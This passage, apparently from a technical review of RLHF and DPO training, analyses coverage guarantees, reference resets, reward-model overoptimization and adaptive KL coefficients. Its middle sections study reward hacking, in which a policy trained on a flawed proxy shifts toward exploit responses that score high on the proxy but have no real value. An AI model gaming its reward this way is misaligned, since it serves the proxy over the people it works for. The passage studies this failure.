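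Some evidence suggests that language models trained on problems with checkable answers suffer similar losses. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that problems with low success rates become less and less likely to be solved, and that learning from the policy's own responses gives no signal to reverse this. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing collapse that spreads between related prompts. Both accounts involve interference between prompts, which cannot occur in an example with a single prompt. They support the claim that coverage shrinks in practice, but not this mechanism.

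### Approximate policy mirror descent

The theory's remedy is approximate policy mirror descent, a template for algorithms that reset the reference every round and train close to that round's optimum with a strong KL penalty. The optimum multiplies every probability by exp(r/β) before rescaling. Unlike a REINFORCE update, this factor does not depend on how common a response already is, so the best response gains on the second-best in every round and coverage never gets worse. If each round reaches its optimum, the shortfall after i rounds is at most β · log(C)/i, where C is the base model's coverage. With C = 6 and β = 1, the policy is within 0.01 of the maximum after 180 rounds.

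By the β/i equivalence, a fixed reference with a much smaller β has the same optimum as a reference updated each round, but gradient steps may take too long to reach it. A small gradient shows that a policy is near its optimum only if the policy gives reasonable probability to the responses that are likely under the optimum. A strong penalty ensures this by keeping each round's optimum close to the round's starting policy. In the guarantee for one PPO-like algorithm, no response is more than e⁴ (about 55) times as probable under the round's optimum as under the current policy.

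Real training doesn't solve each round exactly, and errors accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that T rounds are enough if each ends within a KL divergence of

1/(64 · C · T² · log(eT))

of its optimum. The final shortfall is then at most β · log(2C)/T, and for most prompts every policy along the way gives an optimal response at least half as often as the base model. For C = 6, β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.01, this means 249 rounds, each accurate to about 6 billionths of a nat, and "most" means at least 80% of prompts.

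That level of accuracy is sufficient but may be far higher than necessary. In the milder example, Huang and colleagues reset the reference periodically and used a β of 1.28, about 30 times the coefficient in the run with a fixed reference. The policy reached an average reward of 0.99 after 2,911 steps when they reset every 100 steps, and after 520 when they reset every 10. Training was therefore faster when each round was solved less accurately. Even so, they suggest that the one to four gradient steps per round common in practice may be too few.

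### Which algorithms have guarantees

Huang and colleagues call an algorithm coverage-preserving if the number of gradient steps and sampled responses it needs grows at most polynomially with the base model's coverage, 1/ε and the complexity of the policy class. Most of their guarantees assume softmax policies over fixed features. Each prompt-response pair has a fixed list of numbers, its features, and the response's probability is proportional to the exponential of their weighted sum. Training changes only the weights, and the true reward must also be a weighted sum of the same features. This resembles fine-tuning a model whose internal representations are frozen.

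The table shows how the upper bounds grow as ε shrinks, leaving out logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Method in each round | Gradient steps | Sampled responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-NoClip | Gradient ascent on the penalized reward, without clipping | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ |
| PPO-Lite | The same objective with clipping | No general bound | 1/ε³ |
| KimiPO | Regression on rewards, with the mean reward as baseline | 1/ε^3.5 | 1/ε^3.5 |
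| KimiPO-Norm | Regression on rewards, with an estimated exact baseline | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁴ |
| Rebel-OnPolicy | Regression on reward differences between two responses | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ |

The guarantee for PPO-Lite covers any finite set of policies that contains the optimum of every round, even without fixed features. It assumes that some method finds a nearly optimal policy each round. Clipping limits the influence of responses that have become much more probable since the trainer sampled them, which reduces the number of samples needed. Whether clipping alone can preserve coverage is an open question.

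KimiPO follows a method that Moonshot used to train its Kimi models. It fits β · log(π/πₜ), where πₜ is the current reference, to the reward minus a baseline. The exact baseline is β · log E[exp(r/β)], where E averages over the reference's responses, but KimiPO uses the mean reward instead. If rewards of 0 and 1 are equally likely, the mean is 0.50, while the exact baseline is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10. A larger β, meaning a stronger penalty, makes the approximation more accurate, but training then takes more rounds. KimiPO-Norm estimates the exact baseline from extra samples, and Rebel-OnPolicy cancels it by comparing two responses.

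These algorithms all differ slightly from the ones developers run. The PPO and GRPO variants use raw rewards, whereas standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and usually divides by the standard deviation. With clipping, subtracting an average can change the objective's optimum. The theory also treats each response as a single unit, while trainers usually compute a probability ratio for each token.

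### When the reward is a flawed proxy

Huang and colleagues mention that developers commonly use a fixed reference to limit overoptimization, but their theorems use only one reward. If that reward comes from a reward model, the "optimal" responses are the ones with the highest proxy reward, and the guarantee preserves coverage of those responses.

In the earlier example with three responses, the proxy ranks the padded response C highest, but B is the best. Four exact rounds at β = 1 improve coverage of C from 20 to 1.1 but worsen coverage of B from 4 to 12. The gold reward falls to 0.08, even though mirror descent works exactly as the theory predicts.

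Suppose that, in the milder example above, the response with a proxy reward of 1 is an exploit with a gold reward of 0, and the response with a proxy reward of 0.8 also has a gold reward of 0.8. Gold reward rises while the policy moves toward the 0.8 response, then falls as the policy shifts toward the exploit. By the time proxy reward reaches 0.99, gold reward is at most 0.04. With resets every 10 steps, this happens by step 520, compared with step 7,364 for the fixed reference, so the stall would have acted as a crude form of early stopping.

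If the response scored at 0.8 were the exploit instead, resets would help the policy leave it sooner. Faster optimization can therefore raise or lower gold reward at a given step, depending on where the proxy's errors lie. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the related point that an imperfect proxy need not cause gold reward to rise and then fall.

An error in the proxy reward can even speed up learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies how fast true reward rises when policy gradients follow an imperfect proxy. It discusses earlier evidence that mediocre responses can attract the policy at the expense of better ones. In the example with 102 responses, a proxy that wrongly gave the second-best response a reward of 0 would remove this attraction, and REINFORCE would move directly toward the best response. A theory of overoptimization therefore has to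 track the proxy's errors throughout training, not just its accuracy at the start.

To extend the guarantee to gold reward, write the error e as proxy reward minus gold reward, as before. The gold shortfall of the final policy π_T against any comparison policy π′ is then

(proxy shortfall against π′) + (average error under π_T − average error under π′).

Huang and colleagues bound the first term for any comparison policy, including the one that best-of-N sampling produces. Bounding the second term requires an assumption about the reward model. If its errors have thin tails, the earlier bound of σ√(2 KL) applies. With exact rounds, the divergence from the base model never exceeds log C, where C is the base model's coverage of the responses the proxy scores highest, so the average error can rise by at most σ√(2 log C). If those responses have a probability of one in a billion, the limit is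 6.4σ, which is usually too loose to guarantee an improvement. The limit is also the same for any number of rounds, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop.

A useful extension would need a tighter bound on the errors of the policies that training visits, and a rule for choosing the number of rounds. The number of rounds between resets would correspond to N in best-of-N sampling, where theory already addresses how to choose N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) allows for an imperfect reward model and proves that reward hacking hurts performance when N is large, though a well-chosen N can still be optimal under strict coverage conditions.

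Faster optimization also cannot explain the experiment that most favors resets. On Reddit summarization, resetting the reference gave a much higher gold reward than keeping it fixed, at a similar proxy reward. The theory predicts only that proxy reward will rise sooner.

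## Overoptimization in DPO with a fixed coefficient

Policies trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) also get better and then worse as they move away from the reference, even though DPO has no separate reward model. The proxy in DPO is the policy's own implicit reward, β · log(π/π₀). A developer with a separate reward model can fit it first and then optimize a policy against it only a little, but DPO fits the reward and optimizes the policy in the same updates. At every point in training, the policy is already the optimum for its own implicit reward, so any error in that reward is also an error in the policy.

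### Responses outside the data

The DPO loss for a pair depends on the policy only through the margin

u = log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)),

where y₁ is the chosen response and y₂ the rejected one. Multiplying the probabilities of both by the same factor leaves u unchanged. If that factor is below 1, the lost probability goes to other responses, and the loss does not depend on which ones.

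Suppose the dataset in the earlier three-response example has a single comparison, in which the labeler chose the accurate response B over the short response A. The padded response C does not appear in the data.

| Policy | A | B | C | Margin u (nats) | Loss at β = 1 | KL (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C unchanged | 0.317 | 0.633 | 0.05 | 1.72 | 0.164 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
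| A and B both less likely | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.72 | 0.164 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

The last two policies have the same loss, but one is much better than the reference and the other is worse. In the last row, even the chosen response is less probable than under the reference, and the implicit reward is highest for C, although no labeler compared C with another response. A KL penalty computed on the policy's own responses would distinguish the two policies, but DPO does not compute one.

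*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) argues that many policies can minimize the loss equally well, because each comparison constrains only one difference between two log-ratios and there are vastly more possible responses than comparisons. In an extreme case, two labelers disagree, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and the other preferring y₂ to y₁. A policy that splits its probability between y₁ and y₂ then has the same loss as one that always gives an unseen third response.

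They also trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree, first with supervised training on three paths and then with a single preference pair. DPO and two related methods all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs distributed the probability differently. This shows that training can find such solutions, but a language model trained on many thousands of pairs generalizes differently from a tiny network trained on one.

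### What β controls

For a margin u, the loss is −log σ(βu). The finite target of 1/β in the earlier example depended on knowing how often people choose y₁, but most datasets have only one label per pair. With a single label, the loss keeps falling as u grows for any β, so β does not determine where training ends.

β determines how long a pair keeps influencing the policy. Apart from a constant factor of β, which optimizers such as Adam largely cancel, the weight of a pair in the gradient is σ(−βu), where u is the margin. This weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.1 when βu reaches about 2.2, which corresponds to a margin of 22 nats for β = 0.1, 110 nats for β = 0.02 and 1,100 nats for β = 0.002. The learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the data itself determine how far the policy moves toward that margin. In Huang and colleagues' comparison with χPO, for example, DPO's win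 rate fell with each increase in the number of passes at the same β.

Two related methods replace the loss but keep the margin:

| Method | Loss for one pair | Effect when u exceeds 1/β |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βu) | Keeps increasing the margin, ever more weakly |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βu) | Stops changing the margin |
| IPO | (βu − 1)² | Pulls the margin back to 1/β |

IPO therefore has a finite target even with one label per pair. But all three losses depend on the policy only through u, so each loss has the same value for the last two policies in the earlier table.

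### Win rate against KL

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues ran what is still the closest counterpart to Gao and colleagues' sweep of β for reinforcement learning. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. For the gold reward, they used the win rate of the resulting summaries against those in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 held-out posts.

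With DPO, IPO and SLiC, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. In runs with a small β, Rafailov and colleagues often found the best win rate after a quarter of one pass over the data, while KL kept growing afterward, so repeated exposure to the same pairs cannot have caused the decline. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the larger ones at the same β and overoptimized almost immediately. DPO and SLiC behaved alike, but IPO reached lower KL at the same β and showed little or no overoptimization with the largest model. A smaller set of runs with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a dialogue dataset showed the same rise and fall.

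The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also described these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL fitted about as well, so the data support measuring distance by √KL more than they support the formula's logarithm. The fitted curves cover runs with different coefficients, which suggests that β mostly determines where a run falls on a curve, as in reinforcement learning. Comparing win rates between runs with different β at equal KL would test this directly.

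A developer would have trouble detecting the decline from training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was closely related to the win rate. For IPO, accuracy was weakly related to the win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. The relation disappeared among models of the same size.

Rafailov and colleagues examined whether longer answers explained the overoptimization. They measured how well length alone predicted the implicit reward of a model's own responses, and found that it did so best for the smallest model and for runs that stayed close to the reference model. They then trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with an extra term that discounts length. This changed the relation between KL and win rate, but the win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may even have been worse. Length is therefore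 only one of the errors that DPO amplifies.

The fall in the probability of chosen responses turned out to be a poor warning sign of overoptimization. The reference model has usually been fine-tuned on the chosen responses, so they resemble its own output. The average of log(π/π₀) over the reference model's responses is −KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is never positive and falls as the policy moves away from the reference. Chosen responses should therefore become less likely on average even in a successful run. In the experiments, the win rate improved at first as their probability fell, and declined only after that probability had fallen further.

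### The 2026 sweep

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) ran a newer sweep in *GAW-PO* with a more recent model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, which they trained for one pass over about 209,000 preference pairs. They tried seven values of β from 0.2 down to 0.002 and averaged the scores on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. Standard DPO scored highest at about β = 0.02. Its score fell sharply at smaller values, and at 0.002 it had lost almost all of its performance.

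Dutulescu and colleagues keep the DPO loss in their own method but give each token of the rejected response a weight between 0 and 1. A rejected response often contains correct steps, and standard DPO makes those less likely too. To find those steps, they compute the parameter change that would make each rejected token more likely. If this change points in the same direction as the change that would make chosen responses more likely, the token gets a lower weight. They compute the weights once, before training, which takes about as much compute as one and a half training runs.

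With these weights, the average score kept improving as β fell, reaching 47.8 at 0.002, the smallest value tested. The supervised model scored 39.9, and standard DPO scored below 47.8 at every β. The method therefore raised the best result as well as widening the range of safe coefficients. It is less clear whether it raises the reward-KL frontier, because the evaluation did not include KL or any judgment of open-ended answers.

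Much of the benefit comes from weakening the penalty on rejected responses. At β = 0.002, giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489 produced an average score of 45.7, and random weights with about the same mean produced 44.5. More than half of the method's 2.1-point advantage over equal weights came from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where the method scored 75.4 and equal weights scored 62.4. A close variant of the method scored 63.0 on that benchmark, so the benefit of choosing tokens carefully is less certain than the benefit of lowering the weights.

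If w is the weight on the rejected response, lowering both log-ratios by k changes the weighted margin by −(1 − w)k. The change is zero when w = 1 and about −0.5k when w = 0.489, so with the smaller weight, moving probability from both responses to unseen ones increases the loss. In the three-response example, the weighted margin is 1.32 for the policy that leaves C unchanged and 0.73 for the one that mostly answers with C.

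The sweep is better evidence than the main comparison because it used the same learning rate for both methods. In the main comparison, at β = 0.1, the new method beat DPO by 0.97 points, but its learning rate was five times DPO's.

### Adding a supervised loss

Another repair is to reward the policy directly for keeping the chosen responses likely. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, call the combination regularized preference optimization (RPO). Its loss is

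DPO loss − ηβ · E[log π(y₁|x)],

where the average runs over chosen responses and η sets the strength of the added term. In DPO, β changes the size of the gradient for each pair, while the added term also changes its direction. In the example table, −log π(B) is 0.46 for the policy that leaves C unchanged and 1.61 for the one that favors C, so the combined loss favors the better policy.

The theoretical argument starts from a pessimistic objective. For each policy, an imagined adversary picks a reward function r that fits the comparisons reasonably well but makes the policy look bad. The best policy maximizes

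min over r of { η · ( E[r] − E₁[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ) + L(r) },

where E averages over the policy's responses, E₁ over the chosen responses, and L(r) is the reward model's loss on the data. Subtracting E₁[r] is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

Under certain conditions on the set of reward functions, the maximum and the minimum can be swapped. For a fixed r, the best policy is then the reference policy tilted by the reward, for which E[r] − β · KL equals the average of β · log Z(x). Replacing r with β · log(π/π₀) + β · log Z cancels the terms with Z. Apart from a constant, this leaves the DPO loss plus −ηβ · E₁[log π], a supervised term that comes from the adversarial choice of r.

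Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's shortfall from any comparison policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of preference comparisons. The data need to cover only the responses of that comparison policy, not every response the trained policy might give. The bound also contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the range of possible rewards. This factor is about 14 for R = 1 but more than 22,000 for R = 5, so the guarantee is weak at realistic dataset sizes when the range of rewards is wide.

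They tested RPO on two 7-billion-parameter chat models, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, with the same β as the DPO baseline.

| Measure | Mistral, RPO | Mistral, DPO | Gemma, RPO | Gemma, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 preference between the two | 56.0% | 44.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| MT-Bench score (1 to 10) | 7.38 | 7.28 | 7.92 | 7.69 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | 23.3% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 15.4% |

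All the differences favor RPO, but they are small. GPT-4's preferences come from 150 prompts per model, which gives a standard error of about 4 points. Without a sweep of β or a measurement of KL, we cannot tell from the table whether RPO reaches a better optimum or just stops closer to the reference model.

Liu and colleagues also cite the higher probability of chosen responses under RPO as evidence of less overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues' results weaken that argument, because the win rate initially improved while this probability fell. A strong supervised term could therefore prevent some useful changes as well as harmful ones.

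### When DPO and RLHF are equivalent

The derivation of DPO starts from the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, which may suggest that both methods aim for the same policy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that they do so only if that optimum gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. For every pair, this requires

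log(π₀(y₁|x)/π₀(y₂|x)) > −(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β.

If the rejected response is too much more likely than the chosen one under the reference, the reward difference cannot reverse their order. This happens in the original three-response example at β = 1. The reward model scores B one point above A, but A's log-probability under the reference is higher by log(0.70/0.25), or 1.03 nats, so the optimum still gives A a probability of 0.400 and B only 0.389.

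When the condition fails, a policy can have a lower DPO loss than the reference and still assign a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one. The gradient also weakens before the policy ranks the chosen response higher. If the reference's log-probability is 47 nats higher for the rejected response and β is 0.1, the pair's gradient weight has dropped to about 2% of its starting value by the time the policy assigns both responses equal probability.

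The claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if this condition holds is too strong. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution behind DPO is valid either way. Their proof of equivalence assumes that labels follow the rates the Bradley-Terry model predicts, while their proof of the converse assumes that y₁ is always chosen. With labels at the predicted rates, DPO reaches the right ratio even in the example that violates the condition. People choose B over A 73% of the time, so the best margin is 1 nat and B's probability becomes 0.97 times A's, as at the penalized optimum. With y₁ always chosen, DPO pushes the margin toward infinity even when the condition holds. The two methods therefore differ because each pair has few labels and most responses are never compared, not because of the order of the two probabilities.

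With Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, 45.5% of the pairs violated the condition. The reference's log-probability difference between the two responses had a standard deviation of 47 nats, while the reward difference divided by β averaged only 0.2. Longer responses usually have lower total probabilities, so part of this spread may reflect length rather than quality.

Yang and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from βu for each pair, with a larger amount when the reference gives both responses low probability. The policy must then reach a larger margin before the gradient fades. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.1% to 26.6%. When they first fine-tuned the reference on rejected responses from 20% of the data to weaken it, DPO reached 17.2% and the new method 27.6%.

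The subtracted amount does not depend on the policy, so the new loss still does not directly restrain responses outside the data. A smaller β would also have kept DPO's gradients strong for longer, so a fair test would need to tune β for DPO on each spoiled reference.

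## Adapting the coefficient or the reference in DPO

With a fixed β, a preference pair's influence on the policy shrinks as its margin u grows, at a rate that is the same for every pair. Several methods change this by adjusting β or the reference model during training. β-DPO sets β for each batch of pairs, and ε-DPO sets it for each pair. DualLoop-DPO raises β on uncertain batches and uses a slower rule to follow a KL target. TR-DPO keeps β fixed and updates the reference model. The papers introducing these methods all report better benchmark scores than standard DPO, but only two plot quality against KL.

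### What a larger β does to one pair

The weight of a pair in the DPO gradient is β · σ(−βu). Raising β increases the first factor, but it also shrinks the second when the policy already favors the chosen response (u > 0).

| Margin u (nats) | Weight at β = 0.05 | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 0.176 |
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.024 |
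| 40 | 0.0060 | 0.0018 | 0.0001 |

The two effects balance when βu is about 1.28, which is a margin of 12.8 nats at β = 0.1. Raising β strengthens the update on ambiguous pairs, whose margins fall below this point, and weakens it on pairs the policy already separates clearly.

Optimizers such as Adam largely cancel a lasting change in β for all pairs, but not differences in β between pairs in the same batch or sudden jumps in β from one batch to the next.

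### A coefficient for each batch

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) first tested how the best β depends on the data. They used HH, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons between chatbot answers, in which the two answers are often close in quality. They then made a second dataset with wider gaps by replacing the rejected answers in HH with the output of a small supervised model. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from 42% to 33% with the close pairs, but a larger β tended to raise the win rate with the wider gaps. They concluded that β should be small for close pairs, which are informative, and large for pairs with a wide gap, which can cause overfitting.

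Ordinary datasets don't state the gap, so β-DPO estimates it from the policy. Let M = β₀ · u be a pair's implicit reward margin at a baseline coefficient β₀, usually 0.1. The coefficient for a batch is

β = β₀ · (1 + α · (M̄ − M₀)),

where M̄ is the batch's average margin, M₀ is a running average over earlier batches and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Values of α between 0.6 and 1.0 usually worked best. Before computing β, the algorithm replaces M₀ with 0.9 · M₀ + 0.1 · M̄.

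Suppose that M₀ stands at 1.0 and α is 0.6. The table shows two possible next batches.

| Next batch | Average margin M̄ | Updated M₀ | M̄ − M₀ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs | 2.0 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.154 |
| Ambiguous pairs | 0.2 | 0.92 | −0.72 | 0.057 |

The clear batch gets 2.7 times the coefficient of the ambiguous one. Differences this large should be rare in practice, because random batches of 64 pairs have similar average margins. If individual margins have a standard deviation of 1, the batch average has a standard deviation of 0.125, which typically changes β by only about 7%.

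β-DPO also filters each batch. It keeps 80% of the pairs, sampling them with weights that follow a normal curve centered on M₀, so a pair two standard deviations from the average has about a seventh of the weight of a typical pair. This tends to remove very easy pairs as well as pairs that the policy ranks strongly against the label, which may be mislabeled.

In the main test on HH, GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the chosen answers in the dataset.

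| Method | Win rate, Pythia 410M | Win rate, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| Varying β only | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| Filter only | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| Both (β-DPO) | 30.2% | 57.1% |

The filter produced most of the gain for the small model, and the varying coefficient mattered more for the larger one. Neither needs extra passes through the model, because DPO already computes the margins.

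One ablation raises doubt about how much the adaptation contributes. With M₀ fixed at 10 instead of following the running average, the larger model's win rate was 56.8%, almost as high as with the full method. At that M₀ and α = 0.6, the formula gives a negative β for any average margin below 8.3, so either the margins were very large or the software imposed a minimum β. If it imposed a minimum, the run used a small, nearly constant β and still achieved most of the improvement.

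Wu and colleagues report win rates after training but do not measure KL. Their closest evidence on overoptimization comes from varying the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model gives its less probable responses. At a temperature of 1, where responses follow the policy's actual probabilities, DPO's win rate fell to 25%, while β-DPO's was 54%. This suggests that β-DPO left less probability on bad responses, but a larger fixed β might have done the same.

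They also tried the formula on single pairs. On a mixture with 40% wide-gap pairs, DPO had a win rate of 29.2%, the batch rule 34.9% and the pair rule 16.8%. They attribute the pair rule's result to outliers, which receive extreme coefficients. Without a minimum for β, the formula can also reverse an update. For example, if M₀ is 1 and α is 0.6, a pair with a margin of −1 gets a β of −0.02, and training then favors the rejected response.

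### A coefficient for each pair

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, set β for each pair with a different test. Their method, ε-DPO, checks whether a slightly smaller or slightly larger coefficient would separate the two responses better. The candidates are

β⁻ = β/(1 + ε) and β⁺ = β/(1 − ε).

Training a policy for each candidate β would take far too much compute, so the method estimates those policies from the exact solution. If π is the optimal policy for β, the optimal policy for β/λ is proportional to π₀^(1−λ) · π^λ. The method applies this one token at a time, treating the current policy as optimal for the current β. It estimates the next-token logits for β⁻ as (1 + ε) times the current policy's logits minus ε times the reference's, and those for β⁺ as (1 − ε) times the current policy's logits plus ε times the reference's.

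They then compute z = log π(y₁|x) − log π(y₂|x), the log-probability lead of the chosen response, under all three policies:

- if z falls steadily from β⁻ through β to β⁺, the pair uses β⁻;
- if z rises steadily, the pair uses β⁺;
- otherwise, the pair keeps β.

After each update, the average of the coefficients in the batch becomes the new β.

For a very small ε, differentiating z turns this into a comparison between u and D₁ − D₂, where D₁ is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference's next-token distributions, summed over the positions of the chosen response, and D₂ is the same sum for the rejected one. The pair gets the smaller coefficient if u > D₁ − D₂ and the larger one if u < D₁ − D₂, so a large positive margin tends to lower β. This agrees with measurements by Lee and colleagues on policies trained with DPO, where the pairs that would get a larger coefficient had smaller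 margins on average. They point out that β-DPO instead raises β when the margin is large.

Each adjustment is small, but β can drift. Suppose ε = 0.01, and 70% of the pairs in every batch receive the smaller coefficient and 30% the larger. β then falls by 0.4% per update and by about a third after 100 updates. In such a run, ε-DPO would act partly as a schedule that relaxes the penalty.

The method needs no extra passes through either model because it reuses scores that DPO already computes. But it needs the scores for the whole vocabulary, so computing the reference model's scores in advance requires storing far more than the single log-probability per response that DPO uses.

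Lee and colleagues tested how answer quality varied with KL. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on HH with four starting coefficients from 0.5 to 0.01, and PairRM, a small preference model, judged the answers. The best ε-DPO policy beat the best DPO policy, which suggests that ε-DPO has a higher reward-KL frontier, at least near that point. However, four coefficients per method is a coarse sweep, and a learned judge may share some of the policy's errors.

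They also tracked KL and win rate for a Llama 3 model during one pass over the data. Both rose faster with a larger ε. A lower fixed β could produce the same pattern, so this test provides little evidence about overoptimization.

### Two feedback loops

DualLoop-DPO, from Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, combines a quick response to uncertainty with a slow response to KL. The fast loop sets

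β = β_base · (1 + 4H),

where H is the entropy of the batch, a measure of the model's uncertainty. An entropy of 0.5 triples the coefficient. The slow loop adjusts the baseline:

β_base ← β_base · exp(0.01 · (K − κ)/κ),

where K is a moving average of the KL and κ is the target, 0.04 by default. This is the exponential target-KL controller from reinforcement learning, with a range of 10% around the target in which nothing changes and limits of 0.05 and 2 on the baseline.

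The slow loop has little time to act in the reported runs, which last 120 steps. If KL stayed at twice the target throughout, the baseline would rise by a factor of 3.3. At the start, when KL is near zero, the baseline falls by about 1% per step.

The two loops also assume conflicting effects of β. Chai argues that a high β amplifies updates and makes the policy drift, yet the slow loop raises β when the policy has drifted too far. Judging by the weights in the first table, raising β would increase the drift if most margins are still small. An optimizer such as Adam would cancel much of a gradual rise in gradient size, so the main effect would be that clear pairs pull less on the policy. The slow loop could then work as intended, while the fast loop would act more like a temporary increase in the learning rate.

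The experiments are too small to settle this. Chai trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on about 300 pairs with one random seed, and two language models judged the answers. They preferred DualLoop-DPO to the untrained model in 87.0% of comparisons and to DPO with a fixed β in 86.3%. These figures do not fit well with a preliminary test on 50 prompts, in which the same fixed β beat the untrained model 84% of the time according to one judge and 92% according to the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if DualLoop-DPO beats the fixed β 86.3% of the time, it should beat the untrained model about 97% of the time rather than 87.0%.

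The judges also disagreed about how often DualLoop-DPO was better than the other adaptive methods. GPT-4o-mini preferred it to β-DPO and to ε-DPO in about 91% of comparisons, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 64%. Removing the fast loop lowered the win rate against the fixed β from 86% to 80%, so most of the advantage did not depend on that loop. On safety prompts from HH, the judges preferred DualLoop-DPO to the untrained model only 30.5% of the time. Chai does not report the extra resources needed for training or a curve of quality against KL, and 120 steps are too few to test long training.

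### Clear pairs and ambiguous pairs

Work outside text generation adds two more rules. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, train image generators with a variant of DPO. A separate reward model scores both images in each pair, and they multiply β by 2σ(g) − 1, where g is the gap between the scores. A gap of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.24 and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. A second factor falls from 1 to 0.5 during training.

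In the ablation on the FLUX image model, the gap factor alone raised the HPSv2.1 preference score from 31.08 to 31.66, the schedule alone raised it to 31.13, and both together raised it to 31.71. HPSv2.1 was also used to label the training pairs, but the gap factor raised three of the four other metrics too. Because the factor is always below 1, it also lowers the average β, and the ablation has no run with a smaller fixed β to separate that effect.

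Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, train language models to pick the next item for a user. Each example contains one item the user chose and others the user did not, sometimes 15 or more. Their method, DynamicPO, keeps the rejected items that the model distinguishes least well from the chosen one and gives each its own coefficient. With their settings, the coefficient lies between 0.5 and 1.5 times the baseline and is lowest for items that score close to the chosen one and far above those that are easy to distinguish from it.

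| Method | β on clear pairs | β on ambiguous pairs | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | Higher | Lower | Average implicit margin of the batch |
| ε-DPO | Mostly lower | Mostly higher | Change in z when β changes slightly |
| DualLoop-DPO | Near the baseline | Higher | Entropy of the batch |
| Lu and colleagues | Higher | Lower | Score gap from a separate reward model |
| DynamicPO | Higher | Lower | Likelihoods of the chosen and rejected items |

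The rules differ because a small or negative margin has several possible causes. The two responses may be close in quality, the policy may not have learned an obvious difference yet, or the label may be wrong. β-DPO assumes that close pairs are high-quality data and that very clear pairs add little information. ε-DPO assumes that confusing pairs need a stronger signal. DualLoop-DPO assumes that uncertainty comes from the model, not from noisy labels. Chai checked this by judging 90 prompts three times, and the verdicts changed in about 7% of cases at every level of entropy. This is stronger evidence that the judge is consistent than that the labels are accurate.

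An experiment by Wu and colleagues complicates their assumption that pairs with small margins are especially informative. Of the filters they tried, removing the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients from each batch improved performance the most. These pairs had the smallest margins, and the researchers suspect that many had flipped labels. Such pairs would lower the batch's average margin, and therefore β, just as informative pairs would.

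A smaller β also weakens the push on ambiguous pairs at first, although β-DPO intends to strengthen it. At a margin of zero, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.057 cuts a pair's weight from 0.050 to 0.028. The weight then falls more slowly as the margin grows, but this helps only if the policy reaches a large enough margin. Lee and colleagues raise a similar objection and suspect that the low weight on confusing pairs explains why β-DPO's rule failed for single pairs.

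The recommendation results suggest that these rules may not carry over between tasks. When Hu and colleagues added β-DPO's rule to their selection of rejected items, accuracy fell by 0.32%. They argue that the direction and size of the adjustment, and whether it applies to a batch or a single example, can depend on the task. Their own rule moves β in the same direction as β-DPO, so direction alone cannot explain the drop. The drop is also small, and they do not report how much it varies across seeds.

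The full method raised accuracy on a music dataset from 58.5% to 66.6% and increased training time by 0.85%. Without the adaptive β it still reached 65.9%, so choosing the rejected items mattered far more than adapting β. The experiments also show quality falling while the training loss improves, but they track this against a growing number of rejected items, not against KL.

### Preference strength as a random variable

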